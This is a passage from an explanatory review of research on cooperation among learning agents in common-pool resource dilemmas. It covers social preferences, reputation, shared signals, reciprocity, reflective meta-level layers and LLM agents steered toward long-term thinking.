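In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents using estimated rewards ate their apples about four times later in the episode than selfish agents did, which is a sign of restraint. Scores rose from 211 to 416, but a control that only rescaled each agent's own reward reached 302, so valuing others' rewards may explain only part of the rise. With true rewards, one agent took about 560 of the benevolent group's 657 points, which is closer to a monopoly than to shared restraint.

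Inequity aversion collapsed with true rewards, whereas envy had succeeded in Harvest in 2018. A target hit by the beam lost 50 points, so agents averse to being behind had a reason to fire. The damage varied enormously between runs. The later experiment also had seven agents instead of five and used a different learning method, so it is unclear what turned useful punishment into mutual retaliation.

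These methods also did worse in larger groups. In Cleanup, the harvest of inequity-averse agents with true rewards fell from 820 with three agents to 345 with seven. In Commons Harvest with nine agents, nearly every kind of socially motivated agent had heavy losses. Escape Room remained solvable with up to twelve agents, but only two or three of the 16 versions tested came close to the best result with five or more.

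### Remembering who has already paid

Although cooperative groups solved Escape Room, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated earnings over many episodes. An agent that had earned more than the others got less reward from further gains.

With the ledger, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever, and even the worst-off gained on average, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13. Each agent pulled the lever in the first step about 35% of the time, independently of the others. At that rate, exactly three of the five would pull together in only 18% of first steps, which matches what the researchers observed.

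Giving benevolent agents their own standing in the ledger as an extra input did not recover the lost points, and neither did replacing the private ledgers with one accurate ledger for everyone. The agents had a record of who had contributed, but no way to agree on whose turn it was.

### When recurrent memory helped and when it did not

Mohamed and colleagues also compared agents with and without recurrent memory. They limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 cells and trained a recurrent version, with a gated recurrent unit, and a feed-forward version, with no recurrent state. The average group totals were approximately:

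| Game and agents | Feed-forward | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, benevolent, true rewards | 1,900 | 2,196 |
| Cleanup, benevolent, estimates | 1,280 | 1,725 |
| Cleanup, inequity-averse, estimates | 0 | 400 |
| Commons Harvest, benevolent, estimates | 646 | 482 |

Recurrent agents did better in Cleanup but worse in Commons Harvest. One possible reason is that an agent in the Cleanup orchard may not see the river, so remembering how dirty it was helps, while in Commons Harvest the apples that determine local regrowth are usually in view. Selfish recurrent agents earned only three points in Cleanup, so memory without a social preference did not help there.

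Mohamed and colleagues doubled the recurrent agents' training in Commons Harvest from 7 million to 14 million steps to test whether they needed more practice. Benevolent agents with estimates barely changed, so they still performed worse than the feed-forward version. The researchers conclude that training time was not the problem. But benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving, so at least one kind of recurrent agent had been undertrained.

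The comparison doesn't isolate memory, because several other things differed:

- Recurrent agents also received their own previous action and reward as inputs. Knowing its last action was what let some of Malenfant and Richards's recurrent agents succeed in the key task.
- Their networks had extra components, including a connection that let information bypass the recurrent layer.
- The researchers tuned each version separately, using only two runs per setting. This can pick a poor setting, and they cite the selfish recurrent agents' three points as an example.
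- Training adjusted the recurrent network over stretches of 64 steps, while an episode lasted 1,000. Memory could therefore do little to help it learn about slow changes in the stock.

A recurrent agent can in principle ignore its memory and act like a feed-forward one, so its lower harvest is probably due to a failure of learning rather than to memory itself. A fairer test would give both versions the same inputs and settings but clear the recurrent state at every step in one of them.

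The limited view also caused problems for inequity aversion. Without memory, inequity-averse agents that used reward estimates earned nothing in Cleanup. The estimates were still accurate, but the look-ahead had to judge positions in parts of the map unlike those the agent knew. Removing the look-ahead raised the harvest to 111, while adding it to agents with true rewards cut their harvest from 573 to zero.

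### Reputation needs a name to attach to

Anonymous totals limit what an agent can learn from its memory here, as they do on the pasture. If four members of a group of five clean the river in every period while the fifth eats apples, the totals are the same whether the members take turns eating or the same one always free-rides.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of anonymity on people and artificial agents in Cleanup. The 120 human participants played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in which players had different colours and could see how much everyone had recently cleaned. It also played seven anonymous episodes, in which the other players all looked alike and each person saw only their own contribution. Half the groups played the anonymous episodes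 first.

The artificial agents had an LSTM with 128 units and learned independently. The researchers trained 120 agents for each condition and then tested them in groups of five. Besides reward from apples, each agent received

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is its own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, falling behind the average costs an agent about 15 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount. The researchers interpret this as a wish not to have a worse reputation than the others, with a weaker dislike of being taken advantage of.

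People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). Groups of people and groups of agents also took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories, and groups that took turns more consistently tended to earn more. The agents had the same kind of LSTM in both conditions, so memory did not guarantee cooperation.

But the experiment does not show that the agents needed to identify one another. Their added reward depends only on their own contribution and the group's average, and an anonymous total would be enough to calculate both. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to the contributions that agents observed, which also corrupted the basis for the reward. The agents may have stopped cooperating because they could no longer tell reliably how much anyone contributed.

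The human experiment is similarly ambiguous, because anonymity removed both the players' colours and the display of others' contributions. A third condition could show everyone the accurate group average without revealing individual contributions. If cooperation survived, that would suggest players need feedback about the group but not individual reputations. If it failed in people but not in agents, the agents' motive would be a poor model of human reputation.

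Hughes and colleagues do not claim that concern for reputation is necessarily what made people cooperate. Their model also assumes that every agent already knows that cleaning the river earns a good reputation. A recurrent network could store others' behaviour but would not supply this shared standard for judging it.

### A calendar for the fishery

The groups in Cleanup learned to take turns by watching one another. Agents that cannot see the others can do this too if they share a signal such as the date. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) simulated fisheries with up to 64 agents. Each agent chose how hard to fish. Apart from any shared signal, it observed only its own last effort and earnings, not the fish stock or the other agents, and nobody changed its reward.

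The researchers then added a number that every agent could see. It rose by one at each step and returned to the start after reaching its maximum. The number had no built-in connection with fishing, but agents could learn to attach different actions to different values. They could use it to take turns, much as shepherds use the days of the week when they agree to graze on different days.

In a group of four, two agents learned to fish when the signal was 1 or 3, and the other two when it was 2 or 4. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. Two agents with a three-step signal took turns fishing on two of the steps and both largely rested on the third, which gave the fish time to recover. Resting helps in this fishery because the same effort catches more when the stock is larger.

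In groups of eight to 64 agents, the signal raised total earnings by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. The percentage gain can be large when a group without the signal quickly exhausts the fishery and earns very little. When fish were plentiful, the gain fell below 10%. The range of conditions in which groups could sustain the fishery was also 46% wider on average with the signal.

Groups of 32 benefited from signals with cycles of anywhere between 16 and 48 steps, so the cycle length did not have to match the group size. Sustaining the fishery was still harder for larger groups. With the signal, groups of eight could sustain it when the stock per agent was 40% of the level at which everyone could safely fish at full effort, but groups of 64 failed even at 80%.

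None of these agents had recurrent memory. An LSTM could in principle replace the signal by counting steps from the start of an episode, but each agent would keep its own count, and they would all have to learn compatible cycles. The signal gives them a common reference point from the beginning. Testing recurrent agents with and without the signal would show how much of its benefit they can reproduce on their own. A similar signal might also help the Escape Room agents, whose ledger showed who had contributed but not who should contribute next.

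Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable strategy with another learning algorithm, with or without the signal. A calendar also doesn't stop agents from fishing out of turn. If a newly trained selfish agent joined an established group and left the calendar intact, that would be stronger evidence that the agents had solved the dilemma and not just coordinated their fishing.

### Agents that match what others give

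Reciprocity can also be part of the reward. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, placed one selfish agent, which they call the innovator, with four imitators in Cleanup and Harvest. Each imitator earned reward from apples but also lost reward in proportion to

(own niceness − innovator's niceness)²

Niceness is a running score in which recent actions count most. In the first version, the researchers defined it by hand. In Cleanup it measured how much waste an agent had removed, and in Harvest whether the agent picked apples with plenty of others nearby. In the second, the imitators learned to estimate how much the innovator's actions raised or lowered their own future rewards.

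In both games, groups with either version harvested much more than five selfish agents did. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and several imitators joined in. In Harvest, selfish agents picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas a perfectly even harvest would average halfway through. Groups with imitators spread their harvest out more.

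In the ten-player public goods game, a selfish agent would have a reason to lead such a group. It would lose 0.7 points by contributing, but nine imitators that each return 0.3 points would bring it 2.7. The designer provides these imitators, whereas an ordinary learner has to find its reciprocators by luck.

The incentive weakens if the group contains more selfish agents. Suppose each imitator in a group of ten matches the average contribution of the selfish agents. With two selfish agents, one extra contribution by either of them brings back 1.2 points, more than the 0.7 that agent gives up. With three, it brings back exactly 0.7, and with four only 0.45. Eccles and colleagues tested only one selfish agent per group in these games, so their results do not show how many selfish agents the method can handle.

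The kind of imitation also mattered. Agents that learned to act like the innovator, but got no reward for matching its niceness, did no better than selfish ones. An imitator has to respond within an episode to what the innovator has just done, or the innovator cannot learn that its own behaviour changes the imitator's. Memory makes this response possible, but the imitator's motive for it comes from the added reward.

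In another test, the researchers filled a group with copies of an innovator that had learned to clean, and let them continue learning without imitators. Contributions and harvests soon fell. The innovator had learned to cooperate with imitators that reciprocated, but its cooperation did not last among other selfish learners.

### Changing the dilemma or solving it

Apart from the calendar, most of these methods change an agent's reward, as Baker's randomised reward sharing did during training. The benevolent agents with estimates kept their own reward, but training favoured actions that improved the others' outcomes. A critic could say that such methods replace the dilemma with an easier game, and for inequity aversion this is true. In the ten-player game, enough guilt makes contributing the best choice when everyone else contributes, even in a single round, where players cannot reciprocate.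 Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that every social preference is meant to change which policies are best for an agent.

Hughes and colleagues partly answer this in their 2025 study. The reputation term can only subtract reward, so the agents could earn a positive reward only by eating apples. By the end of training, the term was small compared with the reward from apples. The researchers think it mainly steered learning towards strategies that the agents would not otherwise have discovered.

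However, a penalty can be small because it deters agents from defecting. If everyone contributes in the ten-player game, guilt takes nothing from any player's reward, yet without it each player would do better to defect in that round. To find out whether a group still depends on an added reward, researchers would need to remove it and let the agents continue learning. The innovators failed a similar test when they lost their imitators.

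Whether a changed reward counts as a solution also depends on who chooses it. A designer who trains the whole group can make every agent feel guilt, and the group will then produce more even as measured by the original reward. But if ten agents have ten different owners, an owner whose agent feels no guilt gets 3.7 when the other nine contribute, and only 3.0 if that agent contributes too. Each owner then has a reason to build a selfish agent, so the owners face the original dilemma when they design their agents.

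Hughes and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Jane Wang and colleagues in which evolution shaped the motives of agents that also learned during their lives. Altruistic motives did not evolve when reproduction depended only on an individual's own rewards, but they could evolve when the reproductive success of group members was linked.

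## Explicit reflective and meta-level layers

After their groups of ten failed, Payne and colleagues proposed adding an explicit meta-level layer to the agents. Their LSTM tracks changes over time within the same network that picks the agent's actions. The new layer would be separate from that network and would examine the agent's strategy instead of choosing each action. Payne and colleagues call it an obvious next step towards agents that can reflect, but they leave its design open.

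Lewis, one of the three foraging researchers, and Sarkadi give a fuller account of reflection in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They distinguish it from deliberation, which means thinking through a decision, such as whether to gather now. An agent that reflects also considers how it makes decisions and the context in which it is acting. In their example, an adult playing chess with a child thinks back over earlier games and may decide that patience matters more than winning.

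They argue that ordinary neural networks cannot do this, because their feedback loops all work at one level and the network has no representation of itself. One of their models for a reflective process is the inner voice Socrates described, which never proposed an action but could stop him from taking one.

### One decision on the pasture

Suppose that ten agents on the pasture have all been greedy for 25 steps. The stock has fallen from 5,000 units to about 4,340, and each agent has 175 units of energy. One agent now has to choose its next threshold. A meta-level layer could help in several ways:

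| What the layer does | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors the trend | The last 25 stock levels | The stock is falling by about 28 units per step |
| Judges the current strategy | The trend, the agent's energy and its threshold | If everyone stays greedy, the pasture will be empty near step 139 and the agent will starve near step 397 |
| Chooses another strategy | A forecast for each threshold, including what the others will do | A threshold of 50 instead of the greedy one |
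| Intervenes from outside the agent | The stock and everyone's harvest | A limit of 2 units per agent per step |

The networks in Payne and colleagues' experiment did not receive the agent's own energy level, which a layer would need to estimate how long the agent can survive.

The layer would also need a model of how the resource grows. If it extended the current decline in a straight line, it would predict an empty pasture in about 153 steps. The pasture would actually be empty in about 114, because a smaller stock regrows more slowly.

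At this point the group can still recover easily. An agent with 175 units of energy and a threshold of 50 gathers nothing for 63 steps. If all ten agents switched to that threshold, the stock would grow to about 5,900 units before any of them needed to gather again. An outside controller could also let the stock recover, to about 5,200 units, by banning all gathering for 37 steps. Each agent would still have about 100 units of energy when the ban ended.

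One member of the group would find any of this harder to discover by experiment than an agent living alone would. Lewis and Sarkadi describe human learning with educational theorist David Kolb's cycle, in which a person has an experience, evaluates it, forms a general idea and then tests the idea. A greedy agent that lives alone could test the idea that gathering less will save the pasture. After 25 greedy steps, the pasture's stock is falling by 2.8 units per step, and if the agent stops gathering, the stock grows by 2.2 units per step.

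If one of ten greedy agents runs the same test, the decline only slows from 28 to 23 units per step. The agent could reasonably conclude that restraint doesn't work. A reflective layer that learns from such experiments would therefore have the same difficulty as the LSTM.

### Reflective governance in the foraging problem

Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis had already combined neuro-evolution with what they called reflective governance in a 2023 conference paper. This was the earlier foraging study in which neuro-evolution alone failed to sustain groups, even over repeated episodes. Payne and colleagues do not say who or what intervened, what information the intervention used, or whether it saved the resource. Their account is therefore evidence that groups without governance fail, but it does not show whether governance works.

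It would matter a great deal whether the intervention came from outside the agents or from a layer inside each one. An outside controller that limits every agent to 2 units per step can save the pasture without any agent learning restraint, much as in the Kant-Q fishery. A layer inside each agent could not guarantee that the others would also hold back.

According to the University of Exeter, Aishwaryaprajna's work before moving there included foraging agents that reflect on their past behaviour, and Payne began a PhD under Aishwaryaprajna's supervision in September 2024. But the group does not appear to have published a test of the layer that the 2024 paper proposed. Whether an individual reflective layer would help ten foragers is still unknown.

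### Sharing confidence about a resource

Reflection could also help a group pool what its members know. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and evaluate one's own thinking, for example by judging how likely one is to be right. Fischer, Wijermans and Schlüter studied its effects in a 2023 simulation in which agents repeatedly made group decisions about a common-pool resource.

The model extends an earlier one based on laboratory experiments with people. Wijermans (2022) explains in *AgentEx-Meta* that the researchers varied the errors in individual judgements, how the group combined those judgements, how individuals updated their knowledge, and the setting in which they decided.

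According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The cognition of the commons*, groups of agents that shared their confidence levels reached more accurate judgements in "kind" environments, where confident agents were usually right. In "wicked" environments, where confidence was misleading, the judgements of such groups gradually became less accurate.

For example, suppose a group can safely take 20 units, and Alice estimates the limit at 20, Bob at 30 and Charlie at 28. The unweighted average of their estimates is 26. If Alice is the most confident and her estimate counts three times as much as each of the others, the average falls to 23.6. If Bob and Charlie are the confident ones and their estimates each count three times as much as hers, it rises to 27.7.

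The pasture could easily be a wicked environment. A greedy agent's energy and reward increase at every step until the resource runs out. If agents based their confidence on recent rewards, greedy agents would be most confident just before the collapse.

Researchers have usually attributed the benefits of communication in a commons to trust or solidarity. The simulation shows that communication can also help by improving a group's knowledge, but better knowledge does not remove a conflict of interest. A selfish agent could gain by confidently reporting that the stock is low, because it could take more if the others held back. A group that relies on shared confidence therefore needs its members to report honestly.

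### Learning which strategy to use

Geng and colleagues ran the clearest test of a layer that chooses among strategies, which they called meta-policy learning. Their agents played the donation game in pairs. Each agent learned how often to use each of a set of strategies, rather than whether to cooperate in each situation. Each strategy responded only to the partner's last move, as with Wolfe and Plotkin's learners. The reward for using a strategy was its expected long-run payoff against the current population.

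The agents started with every strategy equally likely. The population moved first to constant defection, then to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat. After that, it cycled among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation, and a rule that does the opposite of tit-for-tat. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout the cycle.

Comparing whole strategies makes the effects of retaliation easier to learn. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 3. When the partner cooperates, defecting earns the agent 3 points in that round and cooperating earns 2. An agent that learns action by action has to discover that defecting will lose it more points later than it gains now. But if the partner plays tit-for-tat, constant defection earns an average of 0 points per round in the long run, while tit-for-tat earns 2 if both players start by cooperating and make no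 mistakes. A learner that receives these averages doesn't have to connect a defection with its later consequences.

Wolfe and Plotkin's learners, by contrast, ended up defecting permanently when they all learned at the same speed. Each of those learners had one strategy at a time and changed it gradually. Geng and colleagues' agents learned probabilities for many strategies, so some reciprocating strategies could survive while defection was common. This may explain the different outcomes. Geng and colleagues compare meta-policy learning to evolution, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more frequent.

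The experiment covers only pairs, where a separate layer may not be necessary, since Weis and colleagues' agents learned to shape each other without a meta-policy. In a larger group, reciprocators are also less likely to meet only one another. Suppose half of a population uses grim trigger and the other half always defects. In a pair, a player using grim trigger has a reciprocating partner half the time. In a ten-player public goods game, all nine of its co-players use grim trigger only about once in 512 games. In every other game, cooperation breaks down after the first round, so the learner rarely benefits from choosing a cooperative strategy.

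It would also be hard to find out the long-run payoff of each strategy on the pasture. A group that tries constant greed for 139 steps has no resource left to try anything else with. An agent with only one lifetime would have to predict what each strategy would earn, and that prediction would depend on what the other agents would do.

### Language-model agents that consider the future

Language models can make such predictions without learning from repeated collapses. In *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences* (2025), Nguyen, Le and colleagues tried to make the models give more weight to the future. They started from a psychological questionnaire that measures how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. Five of its 12 statements describe concern for the long term, and the other seven describe concern for immediate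 results.

The researchers used the questionnaire in two ways. In the first, they put either the long-term or the short-term statements into an agent's prompt as a description of its character. In the second, they left the prompt unchanged and altered the numbers that the model computes between its input and its output. They ran the model on many texts containing the statements, and extracted the main direction in which its internal state differed between long-term and short-term texts. While the agent played, they added this direction, c, to the model's internal state h at each of a range of layers:

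h + αc

The number α sets the strength of the effect. A positive value makes the agent act more for the long term, and a negative value does the opposite.

The main test used Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B in a text version of the apple-gathering game. Two agents could move between two regions, collect an apple or wait. Each apple was worth 5 points. Each region held at most five apples, and a new one appeared with probability 0.8 per step when the region had four apples and 0.2 when it had one. The game ended if both regions were empty. The agents remembered their last five experiences.

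Agents told only to earn as much as possible soon stripped both regions of apples. Agents with the short-term statements in their prompts were even greedier. Those with the long-term statements often waited when apples ran low, or went to check the other region, and the two agents together earned more.

The improvement seems to have depended on practical advice as well as patience. All the agents received a "basic rationale", which included advice on avoiding uncoordinated actions that could do irreversible damage. Long-term agents with this rationale earned a joint reward 30.75 points higher with Llama and 43.75 points higher with Qwen than the same agents without it, or about six and nine more apples. For agents told only to maximise reward, the rationale raised the joint reward by 8 points with Llama and lowered it by 1 with Qwen.

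The researchers then tested groups of five in a fishery, a pasture and a pollution game similar to those of Piatti and colleagues. These agents, all running Llama-3-70B, could reason at length and talk to one another. Groups with either the long-term prompt or the altered internal state harvested more and preserved the resource for longer than self-interested groups did. The wording used to find the direction c made a large difference. In this comparison, the simple version replaced the questionnaire with a single sentence about preferring long-term or short-term benefits:

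| Game | Total harvest, questionnaire | Total harvest, simple version | Rounds before depletion, questionnaire | Rounds before depletion, simple version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

These are big improvements, but neither method monitors anything. The agent gets the same statements, or the same addition to its internal state, whether the resource is full or nearly gone. Both methods work more like a higher discount factor than like a layer that evaluates a strategy and changes it when necessary.

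When α was above 0.1, Llama agents left apples on the trees even when it was safe to pick them. The resource lasted longer, but the agents did not earn more. Nguyen, Le and colleagues conclude that considering the future is different from making good strategic decisions. With a layer that tracked the stock, an agent could recognize when restraint was no longer needed.

They also mixed long-term and self-interested agents in groups of nine. The group's total reward rose with the number of long-term agents. But they report only the total, so it is unclear whether the self-interested agents earned more than the long-term ones. A short conference paper by Nguyen, Le and colleagues, also from 2025, describes the same framework and adds no independent evidence.

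### Recognising the tragedy and defecting anyway

A reflective layer could forecast a collapse perfectly and still recommend greed. Take the agent from the earlier example, which has to choose a threshold at step 25. It can stay greedy or switch to the threshold of 50. Assuming that moderate agents gather a steady 2 units per step once they have used up their reserves, these are the results:

| This agent | The other nine | The pasture | This agent's future |
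|---|---|---|---|
| Stays greedy | Stay greedy | Empty near step 139 | Starves near step 397 |
| Switches | Stay greedy | Empty near step 153 | Starves near step 178 |
| Stays greedy | Switch | Lasts indefinitely | Survives and keeps adding to its energy |
| Switches | Switch | Lasts indefinitely | Survives with about 50 units of energy |

The agent earns more by staying greedy, whatever the others do. If they are greedy too, it lives more than twice as long as it would if it switched to moderation. If they are moderate, the pasture can support one greedy agent. A layer optimized only for its own agent's reward should therefore lead the agent to stay greedy, and a more accurate forecast would only make that outcome more certain.

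Better reasoning can reduce cooperation in practice. Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models became "trapped in individual rationality" and made groups less cooperative, even when only some members used explicit reasoning. However, van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning models did better in GovSim.

The argument doesn't apply to every case of overuse. In the simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, preserving the shared energy reserve was compatible with each agent's own goal. A layer that made the agents notice this, or give more weight to later rounds, might help without changing their goal. The same is true of a single forager with a long life ahead of it.

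Researchers could test whether the groups fail because they don't foresee the collapse by giving all ten foragers an accurate forecast of the stock under each combination of strategies. If the groups then survived, lack of foresight was probably the cause. If they still exhausted the pasture, better foresight would not be enough. Piatti and colleagues separated these problems in a similar way when they tested how models chose a catch alone. Researchers could do the same for a reflective layer by recording both what it predicts and what the agent then does.

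Lewis and Sarkadi do not say that reflection has to serve the agent's own reward. The inner check they describe could also judge an action by ethical or social standards. A layer with such a standard could block greedy actions even when they would increase the agent's reward. But the standard would then produce most of the cooperation, much as guilt did for the inequity-averse agents, and owners would have the same reason to leave it out.

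### Promises and group rules

A defender of reflection could reply that the table compares the wrong options. Instead of choosing a threshold alone, an agent that understands the dilemma could offer to switch if the other nine do the same. If all ten made that promise and could not break it, they would be choosing between starving near step 397 and surviving together, and any agent that cared enough about the distant future would accept.

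The pasture lacks much of what such a promise needs. The agents cannot make or accept offers, and they can tell whether anyone is still greedy but not who it is. They would also have to allow for mistakes, because in a group of ten, mistakes would soon end an agreement that didn't forgive them.

The agents also have to keep their promise when they reflect further. Suppose that nine agents threaten to return to greed if the tenth stays greedy, then switch, and the tenth stays greedy anyway. If the nine carry out the threat, the pasture will eventually collapse and they will starve, but if they tolerate the greedy agent, they can all live on. A layer that reconsiders the strategy at every step would lead them to back down, and the tenth agent could count on it. The threat works only if the nine are unable, or at least unwilling, to change their minds, and a layer designed to keep revising the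 strategy could make this harder.

The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that an AI system is committed to a norm if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the relevant goal. Roughly, this means that it can adapt itself to keep pursuing the goal well with the resources it has. If the argument is right, a sufficiently reflective agent can have real commitments.

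But reflection is always directed towards some particular goal. An agent that reflects skilfully on how to maximise its own reward is committed to that reward. To be committed to restraint, it would need to direct its reflection towards restraint, and reflection alone does not explain how it would acquire that goal.

Agents could instead agree on a shared rule, such as the limit of 2 units per step. A selfish agent might vote for this rule even though it would not hold back alone, because the rule would also restrain the other nine. Someone would have to monitor each agent's harvest and penalise those who took too much. If punishing others reduces an agent's own reward, each agent would prefer to leave it to the rest, as with shaping in a group.

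Agents may not propose such enforcement themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed by deliberation with rules produced by an outside evolutionary search, in three multi-agent environments. The search reliably discovered costly punishment, in which a member gives up some of its own payoff to penalise another, but no agent proposed it in thirty runs of deliberation. The evolved rules worked better where the group had to act together, but they became brittle when the incentives changed after the search. The study suggests starting from evolved rules and letting agents amend them.

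To use such rules on the pasture, a designer would have to add a way to communicate, a record of who gathered what, and a penalty. Any of these could help a group even without a reflective layer. A fair test would therefore give all three to groups of LSTM agents with and without the layer, and measure how much longer the resource lasts when agents can reflect.
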